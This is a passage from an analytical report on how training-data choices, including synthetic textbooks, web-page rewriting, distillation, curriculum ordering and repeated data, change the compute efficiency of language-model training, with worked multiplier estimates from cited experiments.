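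The result was still strong for such a small model. StarCoder, a public model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6 percent, or 40.8 percent with a helpful prompt. GPT-3.5, which wrote the textbooks and exercises, scored 47 percent.

The next model, phi-1.5, was the same size as phi-1 and trained on the same data plus about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on 20,000 topics, including everyday knowledge. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), it matched models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on nearly all the benchmarks. But a version trained only on filtered web pages also beat every existing model of similar size, so the synthetic text can't account for all of phi-1.5's performance.

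Later models mixed the two kinds of text more heavily. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), phi-3 was trained first on mostly web text for general knowledge, then on a selection of that text together with synthetic data to teach reasoning and particular skills.

For phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, Abdin and colleagues created 50 kinds of synthetic dataset totalling about 400 billion tokens. They started from human-written passages and questions. To find questions of the right difficulty, they had a model answer each one several times and dropped those where all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or unclear). Models also criticised and revised their own drafts, and the team ran synthetic code to check that it worked.

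Training Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens took roughly 8e23 FLOP, about 2,000 times as much compute as phi-1. Microsoft has since released more phi models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code, cites one of them, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning.

### Textbooks, rewriting and distillation

In textbook-style generation, a model receives a topic and writes about it from memory, so it supplies both the facts and the explanation. Rewriting starts with a web page, which a model puts into another form, such as clear prose or questions and answers. Most of the facts come from the page, so a small model may be good enough.

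Distillation aims to pass a teacher model's abilities on to a student, and textbook-style generation often does this too, even when it isn't called distillation. Abdin and colleagues write that the earlier phi models "largely distill" the abilities of GPT-4. Rewriting may also involve some distillation, since the rewriting model can add information or correct mistakes in the original text.

The estimate depends on whether the gains come from clearer writing or from copying a stronger teacher, because an AI at the frontier has no stronger teacher but could still benefit from clearer writing.

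### What controlled comparisons found

Comparing the phi models with their competitors can't isolate the effect of textbook-style text, because the models differ in many ways at once. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure to train more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The baseline was unfiltered text from Common Crawl. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear prose like Wikipedia's, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web.

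Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on web pages, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of text rewritten as clear prose was about 30 percent at every scale tested. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 percent in the smaller experiments, and a mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens.

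The team could not fully explain why mixtures work so well. Synthetic text uses a slightly narrower range of words, and no single source covered all the words in the test texts. But plain web text matched the test texts' word frequencies most closely and still produced worse results than the mixtures, so similar vocabulary can't be the whole reason.

The factor of 5 to 10 was measured against unfiltered web text, which filtering alone would have improved. It also counts tokens for a model of fixed size, whose loss falls towards a floor as it trains on more text. Suppose that more web text could lower the loss by at most another 0.20 after 10 billion tokens and another 0.10 after 100 billion, with this remaining gap halving for every tenfold increase in tokens. If a better mixture lowers the loss by 0.04 at both points, the baseline needs about twice as many tokens to match it at 10 billion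 but about 5.5 times as many at 100 billion, even though the mixture is no better in the second case. A developer with 5.5 times as much computation would train a larger model instead of training the same one on more text, so the saving in computation is probably smaller than the saving in tokens.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports similar gains on benchmarks. In it, DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, describes its own unreleased method. DatologyAI rewrote selected web pages in many styles and trained models on 40 percent rewritten text and 60 percent ordinary web text. On 14 benchmarks, a model with 8 billion parameters needed 23 billion tokens to match the score that the same design reached after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web collection, a 7.7-fold reduction. Compared with Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's collection of rewritten pages, the reduction was 2.7-fold.

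The larger factor also includes the effect of selection, because DatologyAI started from pages it had already selected for quality. A smaller experiment in the same report comes closer to isolating the effect of rewriting. Models with 1 billion parameters were trained on 20 billion tokens, half of them from selected web pages. They scored 45.5 percent when the other half repeated those pages, 49.2 percent when it contained rewritten versions of them, and 48.6 percent when it contained rewritten versions of ordinary pages.

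*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared many rewriting methods under equal conditions. The researchers, mostly from Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The baseline was DCLM, the filtered web collection described earlier.

| What the generator did with each page | Average score on 12 benchmarks |
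|---|---|
| Nothing (DCLM baseline) | 13.8 |
| Summarised it (from *BeyondWeb*) | 13.0 |
| Continued it (from *BeyondWeb*) | 13.7 |
| Turned it into a tutorial | 14.3 |
| Turned it into a list of common questions | 14.5 |
| Wrote varied questions and answers (Nvidia's method) | 14.6 |
| Turned it into a table with a question | 14.8 |
| Turned it into a worked mathematics problem | 15.3 |

Most of the older methods did no better than good web text. Niklaus and colleagues could test only two of the simpler instructions from *BeyondWeb*, so their results don't refute it. They also used the results to build and promote their own dataset, FinePhrase, whose best version scored 17.2. Cosmopedia, an open collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, scored 10.3, below the better web collections.

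The gains were uneven. The table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test in which the model answers questions about a passage, by 18.7 points, which alone raises the 12-test average by about 1.6 points. On HellaSwag, the common-sense test, the score fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn that matching the benchmarks' format more closely is not the same as having better data in general. They did not convert their scores into compute multipliers.

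Rewriting does seem to make poor pages useful for training. In the same experiments, replacing half of a high-quality web dataset with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, reports that training only on rewritten poor pages worked about as well as training on originally good ones.

### Counting the teacher's computation

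The multipliers so far exclude the computation used to write the text. Phi-1 shows how much this can matter. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and generating text takes about 2. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5's training data isn't public, so the 300 billion tokens used below are an assumption.

| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
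| Training phi-1 | 6 × 1.3 billion × 51 billion | 4.0e20 |
| Writing the textbooks and exercises | 2 × 175 billion × 1.2 billion | 4.2e20 |
| Training GPT-3.5 | 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion | 3.2e23 |

Writing the text took about as much computation as training the student, and training the teacher took almost 800 times as much. The table leaves out smaller items, such as phi-1's final training on the exercises (about 6 percent more) and GPT-4's ratings.

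By the same formula, StarCoder's training took about 9.3e22 FLOP, or 230 times as much as phi-1's, and StarCoder scored lower on HumanEval. We take 230 as phi-1's multiplier when only the student's training compute is counted. The table below shows how the multiplier falls when other compute is included. Several students can share one set of textbooks, in which case we divide the compute for writing the textbooks equally among them. In the last column, we also divide the compute for training the teacher.

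| Students sharing the text | Multiplier counting the student and the writing | Multiplier also counting the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 210 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 230 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 130 |

If only one student model is trained on the text and all the compute is counted, the method is less efficient than training StarCoder. The multiplier approaches 230 only if thousands of models are trained on the same text.

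The same arithmetic applies to DistilBERT, the distilled model with 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for 3 percent of the training computation. Training the teacher and one student takes 103 percent of the computation needed to train the teacher alone. If the teacher's computation is divided among 10 students, each student's total is 13 percent, a multiplier of about 8. With 100 students, each total is 4 percent and the multiplier is 25. Distillation can still be worthwhile for a single student, though not because it speeds up learning. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT has 40 percent fewer parameters than its teacher, which makes it cheaper to run.

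Whether to count the computation used to train the teacher model depends on the question being asked. A company that already owns a strong model doesn't have to train it again. If each generation of models takes ten times as much computation as the last, counting all of the previous generation's training adds only 10 percent to the new model's total. For a frontier developer, the bigger problem is whether text from last year's model can teach this year's model anything it wouldn't learn from the web.

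Rewriting costs much less, provided that a small model can do it. Suppose a rewriter with *R* parameters produces a share *s* of the tokens for a student with *N* parameters, and reads about as much text as it writes. The extra cost, as a fraction of the student's training, is

extra cost = (4 × *s* × *R*) / (6 × *N*)

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a third of the training text for a 1-billion-parameter student. Generating that text adds about 1.6 times the compute used to train the student, which cuts the speed-up from 5–10 times to roughly 2–4 times. For a 100-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter rewriter, the added compute is under 2 percent of the student's training compute. If a 3-billion-parameter rewriter produced the text for *BeyondWeb*'s largest model, the speed-up drops only from 7.7 times to 7.0 times.

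Small rewriters seem to be good enough. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement and sometimes did worse. In most of the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, the benefit of using a larger rewriter levelled off at about 1 billion parameters. Their full dataset of 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 GPU hours to generate. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, generated with a 70-billion-parameter model, reportedly took 352,000 GPU hours.

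### How broad are the gains?

Models trained on exercises may do well only on tests that look like those exercises. The phi-1 team checked for this in several ways. A search for 13-word sequences shared by the exercises and HumanEval found four, all harmless. A separate group wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51, compared with 51 and 34 on HumanEval. Phi-1's lead was therefore 1 point instead of 17, though Gunasekar and colleagues took the result as confirmation that phi-1 was ahead.

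"Textbooks Are All You Need" also reports retraining phi-1 after removing exercises that resembled HumanEval problems. Even with 40 percent of the exercises gone, phi-1 scored 45.1 percent on HumanEval, compared with StarCoder's 41.5. But its lead came from the 116 test problems that had a close match among the original exercises. On the other 48, phi-1 scored 27.1 percent and StarCoder 31.2, a difference of only two answers. When fewer exercises were removed, the retrained phi-1 was slightly ahead on the problems without a match.

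So phi-1 seems to be about as good as StarCoder at unfamiliar problems of this kind. That is still impressive for a model trained with less than half a percent of the computation, though StarCoder's trillion training tokens were also meant for more than writing short Python functions. Outside the test, phi-1 could use fewer specialised libraries, and its performance dropped sharply when a request contained grammatical mistakes, perhaps because its training text was so tidy.

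An outside test showed the same pattern in arithmetic. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, tested models on GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new word problems that people wrote to match the popular benchmark GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size and release, while the strongest models from the large companies showed little or no drop.

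Leaked test questions explain only part of this. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k questions tended to show larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. Still, Phi-2's drop was a modest 6 points, and it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters.

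Abdin and colleagues responded to such concerns by removing test questions from the training data more strictly. They also tested phi-4 on the American AMC mathematics contests of November 2024, which took place after they had finished collecting that data. Phi-4 scored higher than similar models and several much larger ones. This is good evidence that the training taught real mathematical skill, at least for contest problems.

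Exercises seem to teach methods well, but a model can only learn an obscure fact from text that contains it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 answered 3.0 percent correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for GPT-4o, the main teacher for its synthetic data. Small models generally do badly on this test, but phi-3 at the same size scored 7.6 percent. Before either model was trained as a chat assistant, phi-4 was also slightly worse than phi-3 on TriviaQA, another test of facts, although it was 9 points better on competition mathematics. Kang and colleagues note that phi-4's developers acknowledge its limited factual grounding and a risk of invented answers.

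### Better teaching or a copied teacher?

Much of the early phi models' gain probably came from the teacher model. GPT-3.5 scored 47 percent on HumanEval, and phi-1, which trained on exercises written by GPT-3.5, scored 50.6 percent. Presentation still mattered, since phi-1 learned from GPT-3.5's text even though Gunasekar and colleagues found many errors in it. But because phi-1 scored close to its teacher, its result is weak evidence that the same method could improve on the most capable models.

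The experiments on rewriting, however, suggest that synthetic text doesn't work mainly by passing on what the generator knows, because if it did, larger generators should write better text. Niklaus and colleagues found that a student with 6.2 billion parameters learned as much from text rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model as from text rewritten by a 27-billion-parameter one. In *BeyondWeb*'s tests, training on plain summaries of web pages gave a score of 46.7 percent, almost the same as the 47.1 percent from Cosmopedia, which a much larger model had written from its own knowledge. Putting the same information into fewer words seems to account for most of Cosmopedia's benefit. These experiments don't rule out that the generator's knowledge matters, because even a small generator was trained on far more text than the students.

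Clarity and correctness may not be the main reason textbook-style text helps models learn. Niklaus and colleagues compared mathematics problems written by two small models. One followed the instructions every time, while the other produced complete solutions only 68 percent of the time. Yet models trained on the second model's text learned more. The first model's text was very repetitive, with 7,619 of 10,000 samples opening with the same word. A human pupil would surely prefer the complete solutions, so a good textbook for people is not necessarily a good dataset for a model.

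Phi-4 offers some evidence that a model can outperform its teacher, in this case GPT-4o. It scored 56 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 51 for GPT-4o, and 80 percent on competition mathematics, compared with 75. GPT-4o did better on most of the other benchmarks. Phi-4's synthetic data also depended on people's work. Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones, and that small errors in the source passages made the text generated from them much worse.

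*BeyondWeb*'s factor of 7.7 over lightly cleaned text comes from both careful page selection and rewriting. If selection contributes a factor of 2 to 5, as the filtering experiments suggest, rewriting contributes roughly 1.5 to 4. This estimate relies on one company's result and on benchmarks that reward a question-and-answer style. It also measures the gain over web pages rather than over human education, which already includes textbooks, worked examples and exercises.

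## The order in which data is presented

Textbooks also put their material in a sensible order, and a developer can do the same with any dataset. Such a curriculum consists of a score, which ranks documents by difficulty or quality, and a schedule, which determines when the model trains on documents with each score.

A pure curriculum uses the same documents as the baseline, the same number of times, so any gain comes from order alone. Many real curricula also change which documents the model reads, for example when the schedule includes more hard text than a random sample would, or when training stops before the last documents.

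### Why order could matter

A language model learns from one small batch of text at a time. For each batch, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust the model's parameters to predict that batch better, and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the same batches in a different order produce a different model.

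Starting with easy text may help because simple, clean examples tend to push the parameters in similar directions, which makes early progress steadier. Some skills also depend on others. For example, a model can't learn much from a proof until it can follow the notation. Networks tend to forget material they haven't been trained on recently, which is a reason to put the most valuable text near the end.

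Random order is still hard to beat. Each batch is a small sample of the whole dataset, so the average step improves the model across all subjects, and no subject is absent long enough to be forgotten. Random order also spaces out and mixes topics, two practices that help human students.

Networks seem to follow a curriculum even without being given one. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained image classifiers on randomly ordered pictures, using 142 combinations of network design and training method, and recorded when each classifier learned each picture. Similar networks learned the pictures in a very similar order. A model that sees easy and hard examples together can learn the easy ones first, although it wastes some computation on hard examples it can't learn yet.

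### Early tests

*A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) traces the idea in machine learning back to work by Selfridge and colleagues on training control systems. Elman later applied it to grammar, and Bengio and colleagues gave curriculum learning its name in 2009. The survey also lists studies in which starting with the hardest examples worked best.

Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to compare easy-first, hard-first and random orders under 180 schedules, each of which gradually enlarged the pool of pictures available for training. With about 100 passes through the data, no order was significantly better than ordinary training. But easy-first order helped when they cut training to about five passes or one, and when they scrambled the labels of 20 to 80 percent of the pictures.

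Both conditions resemble language model training, in which a model sees most of its text only once and much of that text is poor. But at two of the noise levels, 20 and 60 percent, the best schedules never used the mislabelled pictures, so the gain came from selecting data rather than ordering it.

Early results for language models were discouraging. Campos (2021), in *Curriculum learning for language modeling*, tried various curricula based on linguistic difficulty and found no compelling evidence that they helped.

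Entrants in the BabyLM contests train a language model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, the larger limit being roughly as many as a child encounters. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Call for Papers* that they hoped to see curriculum learning, among other approaches. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first round came from changes to network design and training objectives, better text preparation, and searches for better training settings. Only one curriculum method significantly improved results. This fits the experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which putting conversations with younger children first made no clear difference.

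### Sorting text by difficulty

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The researchers trained more than 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on cleaned English web text. Most had 0.5 billion parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens.

They scored difficulty in six ways:

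- how far a document compresses, which reflects how repetitive it is
- the variety of its vocabulary
- a standard readability formula
- its length
- the average number of tokens per word
- its perplexity for an existing language model

Calculating any one of these for 10 billion tokens cost less than $2. The team then tried sorting the data strictly from easy to hard, three schedules that worked through ten difficulty groups, and an "interleaved" schedule that went from easy to hard ten times. They measured how many steps each model needed to match the random-order model's best average score on eight benchmarks. If a curriculum saves a fraction *x* of the steps, its compute multiplier is 1/(1 − *x*).

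| Difficulty measure | Schedule | Steps saved | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | Strict sorting | 17.9% | 1.2 |
| Length | Strict sorting | 27.5% | 1.4 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Ten groups, equal shares | 31.7% | 1.5 |
| Compression | Ten groups, equal shares | 39.5% | 1.7 |
| Compression | Ten easy-to-hard cycles | 41.7% | 1.7 |
| Tokens per word | Ten groups, equal shares | 45.3% | 1.8 |

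The last row slightly overstates the benefit, because that model reached only 99.5 percent of the baseline's best score. Other combinations matched random order or did worse. Sorting by perplexity helped at first, but scores fell towards the end, probably because text that is very hard for a model to predict is often just garbled.

Some of the gain comes from leaving out the hardest text. A strictly sorted model that matches the baseline after 72.5 percent of its steps has not yet read the hardest 27.5 percent of the text. To separate this effect from that of order, Zhang and colleagues took the text that three of their best models had read before their peak performance, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models beat the random baseline, so the selection helped. They still did worse than the models that read the same text in order, so order helped too.

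The schedule with "quadratic" pacing selects more strongly, taking about a quarter of the training text from the hardest tenth of the documents and less than 1 percent from the easiest tenth. The interleaved schedule avoids both problems because the model sees equal amounts of every difficulty level within each billion tokens. Its multiplier of 1.7 is therefore the best evidence for an effect of order alone, although only two of the six difficulty measures gave a consistent advantage with this schedule.

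With about 30 combinations to choose from, a few would look good by luck. The team repeated six of the best, including both successful interleaved versions, twice more, and the advantage held on average. The benchmarks are a bigger concern. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 19 percent on the harder part of ARC, the school science test, where guessing gives about 25 percent, and 49 percent on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50. When scores rise this little with more training, a small improvement in score can look like a large saving in training steps.

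Curricula also worked as a warm-up before ordinary training on randomly ordered data. After a first phase sorted by variety of vocabulary, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's best score was up to 3.5 percent higher than the baseline's, and a 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 percent. In another test, with the warm-up sorted by readability, the model matched the baseline's best score in 40 percent fewer steps, a multiplier of about 1.7.

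Sorting training text by difficulty may also sort it by subject. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments with three linguistic curricula on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. Sorting the text changed when the models saw each source, so the experiments can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject. The curricula made training more stable in small models, but the models went through the same phases of learning whatever the order of the text.

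### When the best text meets the smallest steps

Sorting data by quality, with the best text last so that the model remembers what matters most, often fails because developers usually lower the learning rate during training. Each gradient contains some noise from the particular documents in its batch. The smaller steps at the end let this noise average out, but they also make the model learn less from the last documents.

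Suppose a developer divides the text into ten equal blocks and puts the best block last. The learning rate starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to its final value. We can roughly measure a block's influence by dividing its learning rate by the sum of all ten rates.

| Final learning rate | Sum of the ten rates | Influence of the best tenth in random order | Influence of the best tenth when it comes last |
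|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.33 | 6.7 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 5.05 | 10% | 0.2% |

With a final rate of 0.1, putting the best text last cuts its influence to less than a fifth of what it would have in random order. The model may also forget less of that text, which would partly offset the loss.

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the filtered web text described earlier. They sorted the documents by the score that the dataset's creators had used to filter it. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

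| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last | Best text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| Falls throughout training ("cosine") | 49.1 | 49.7 | 47.6 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.6 | 50.3 | not reported |
| Constant, with averaging at the end | 49.9 | 51.0 | not reported |

At a constant learning rate, putting the best text last added 1.6 points. But keeping the order random and lowering the learning rate near the end of training added 2.8 points, and with that schedule, putting the best text last no longer helped.

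The team's solution, shown in the last row, was to keep the learning rate constant and average the parameters from six copies of the model saved near the end of training. Averaging reduces noise much as small steps do, but the model still learns at full speed from the best text. This beat the strongest ordinary method by 0.4 points. Lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak also made the curriculum useful.

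To convert points into computation, we need to know how quickly scores rise with scale. A smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model in the same study scored 45.1 with its data in random order, while the larger model scored 49.1 under the cosine schedule. If the two runs were otherwise alike, tripling the computation added 4 points. At that rate, 0.4 points correspond to a compute multiplier of about 1.1.

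These results weaken the case for Zhang and colleagues' larger multipliers. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models, including the baseline, at a constant and fairly low learning rate of 0.0002. When Luo and colleagues trained their smaller model with a peak rate of 0.0001, sorting within three successive portions of the data raised the score from 38.8 to 39.2. Raising the peak rate to 0.003 increased the random-order score to 45.1, and the same sorting then lowered it slightly. Some of the benefit of a curriculum may therefore come from partly compensating for a poorly chosen learning rate.

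*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 610 million parameters did better when its learning rate fell to zero than when it fell to a tenth of its peak, even though the second run used 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer who keeps the rate constant for the sake of a curriculum could therefore lose more than the curriculum gains. The loss may not last, however. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after further training on example answers if their learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining.

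### Saving good text for a late phase

AI developers routinely use one simple curriculum. After training a model on a huge amount of web text, they move to a stage called mid-training, in which they train it on a smaller, better collection, often with extra mathematics and code. The open model OLMo 2 and Microsoft's phi-4 were both trained this way.

A model usually improves at mathematics during a training phase with extra mathematics, but most of the gain comes from the selection of data rather than its timing. To measure the effect of timing, researchers have to keep the total amount of mathematics fixed and change only when the model trains on it.

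*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs of this kind. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters read 200 billion tokens of filtered web text, then another 21 billion tokens, of which 10, 25 or 48 percent were mathematical web pages. When the learning rate fell throughout the second phase, the usual practice of saving all the mathematics for the end gave worse results than starting it earlier and mixing it with web text. At a constant learning rate, saving it for the end worked best.

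Loss on mathematical text was lowest when the learning rate stayed high after the mathematics was introduced and was lowered only in the last 10 to 40 percent of the period that contained mathematics. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, but loss on mathematical text doesn't show which schedule produces the best model overall. In the constant-rate runs, saving the mathematics for the end also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text.

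Benchmark results show the same interaction. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) increased the share of carefully chosen text in the last 10 percent of training. This gave its best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but with a cosine schedule it gave a slightly lower score than leaving the mixture unchanged.

The end of training may not be the best place for high-quality data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested the same high-quality text in different tenths of the training run and found that when the learning rate fell in sudden steps, the best position could be well before the end. The paper also found that this position could be predicted from the training settings, and used the method for a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens.

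Luo and colleagues also tested their method in a mid-training setting, with 29 billion tokens of less thoroughly filtered web text followed by 5 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Sorting all the text by quality and averaging the final copies of the model raised the average score by 1.2 points over the usual two-phase method. Adding a moderate fall in the learning rate brought the gain to just under 1.7 points. At the conversion rate used above, these gains correspond to multipliers of about 1.4 and 1.6.

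The largest test is in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their theory treats low-quality text as having more random error. Cleaner text needs less averaging, so when it arrives a developer can use smaller batches and take more steps with the same number of tokens. Larger batches at the end then reduce the remaining noise.

They tried this on a model with 15 billion parameters during mid-training on 108 billion tokens. The average score was 1.7 points higher than with a learning rate that stays constant and then falls, and 3.0 points higher than with a cosine schedule. If each point were equivalent to as much computation as in Luo and colleagues' tests, the 1.7-point gain would be equivalent to using about 1.6 times the computation, but this is only a guess because the models and benchmarks are so different. The improvement also comes from adapting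 the training method to better text, not from a new order.

### Ordering problems in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Order could matter more here than in pretraining, because the model may learn nothing from problems of the wrong difficulty. Common methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If it solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all of 8 attempts will fail in 92 percent of cases. If it solves the problem 50 percent of the time, the 8 attempts will all succeed or all fail in less than 1 percent of cases. Order has also mattered in related kinds of training. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), which trained models on worked reasoning, an order that adapted to the model's progress did best, followed by easy-to-hard,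 random and hard-to-easy order. In *mR3* (2025), which trained models to judge other models' answers, easy-to-hard order also gave the best validation results. Neither paper reports a saving in training steps, so we can't calculate a multiplier. Skipping problems that are currently too easy or too hard is also partly data selection, like the phi-4 team's choice of questions.

### Order compared with selection

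For pretraining and mid-training, the measured gains from changing the order of the data convert to multipliers of about 1.1 to 1.8, compared with 2 to 5 for careful selection of web text. The lower figures for order seem more reliable, because the higher ones come from weak baselines or rough conversions. A multiplier of 1.2 is less than a tenth of an order of magnitude.

The gains from filtering and ordering also overlap. Luo and colleagues' combination of sorting and averaging added 0.4 points on text that had passed a strict filter, but 1.1 points on text that had not. Sorting helps more when quality varies widely, and filtering removes much of that variation. Multiplying the two full gains would therefore overstate the total.

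These pretraining curricula rank documents by features such as length, vocabulary or similarity to a set of good examples. Unlike a good syllabus, none of them takes into account whether a document explains an idea that a later one needs. In Leyton's experiment with school classes, filling gaps in prerequisites produced a large gain, so ordering documents by prerequisites might achieve more than these experiments suggest. But school courses already follow such an order, so much of the gain would only bring a model's training material up to their standard.

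## Whether the gain holds as models grow

Selecting web text carefully gives a compute multiplier of about 2 to 5, but nearly all the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The estimate is for a system trained with about 1e28 FLOP, and strict filters leave too little text for a run that large.

DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered web collection, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion. Its developer can either loosen the filter and accept worse text, or train on the same good text several times, with the model learning less from each pass.

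### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). Repeating the text a few times barely raised the loss. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters, the final loss was only 0.5 percent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

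They assume that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the repeats gives the number of fresh tokens that would teach as much:

effective tokens = *U* × [1 + *k* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*k*))]

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *k* is a constant estimated at 15.4. At that value, each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the last, and repetition can never make a text worth more than 16.4 times its length in fresh tokens.

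Suppose a developer has a pool of 100 trillion tokens and wants to train on 50 trillion. The best 10 percent of the pool is 10 trillion tokens, so the developer would train on it five times (*R* = 4), which is worth 45 trillion fresh tokens. The best 1 percent is 1 trillion tokens, so the developer would train on it 50 times (*R* = 49), which is worth only 16 trillion. The model would therefore have to learn nearly 3 times as much per token from the stricter selection to match the looser one.

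The required advantage depends on the size of the run:

| Tokens in the training run | Value of the best 10% | Value of the best 1% | Advantage per token the best 1% needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | none |
| 5 trillion | 5 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 1.1× |
| 50 trillion | 45 trillion | 16 trillion | 2.9× |
| 180 trillion | 113 trillion | 16 trillion | 6.9× |

The last row is roughly the training run that 1e28 FLOP would allow at 20 tokens per parameter. If a model learned 10 times as much per token from the best 1 percent of the data as from the best 10 percent, that whole advantage would remain in a run of 1 trillion tokens. It would fall to 3.5 times at 50 trillion tokens and to less than 1.5 times at 180 trillion.

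### How firm is the constant?

The constant of 15.4 comes from 182 training runs, and the formula explains 78 percent of the variation in their results. The formula also assumes that adding parameters brings less and less benefit when data is scarce. Without that assumption, the fit is slightly worse (74 percent) and the constant drops to 2.9. The best 10 percent in the example would then be worth 32 trillion tokens and the best 1 percent only 4 trillion, so a model would have to learn 8 times as much per token from the best 1 percent for the stricter selection to match the looser one.

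Newer measurements also suggest that repeats lose value faster. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. But the average repeat fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With a constant of 15.4, the average repeat should take about 25 passes to fall that far. If it takes only five, the best 10 percent in the example is worth about 30 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion.

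Heavy repetition can also do harm, which the formula doesn't allow for. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could check, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their formula predicted much too low a loss for some models trained for 44 passes. So the estimate of 16 trillion tokens for text seen 50 times is probably too high.

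The best number of passes over a fixed collection also fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when the collection grew in proportion to the model. Repetition is therefore likely to become a problem after fewer passes if a developer keeps training larger models on the same small set of excellent text.

### When looser filters win

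If repeats lose value, the best filter should depend on how much computation the developer has. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this for models that learn to match images with captions. It compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs from the web with training on only the 10 percent whose captions best fit the images, a popular way to filter such data. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the filtered set gave 7.5 percent higher average accuracy on 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered set was better.

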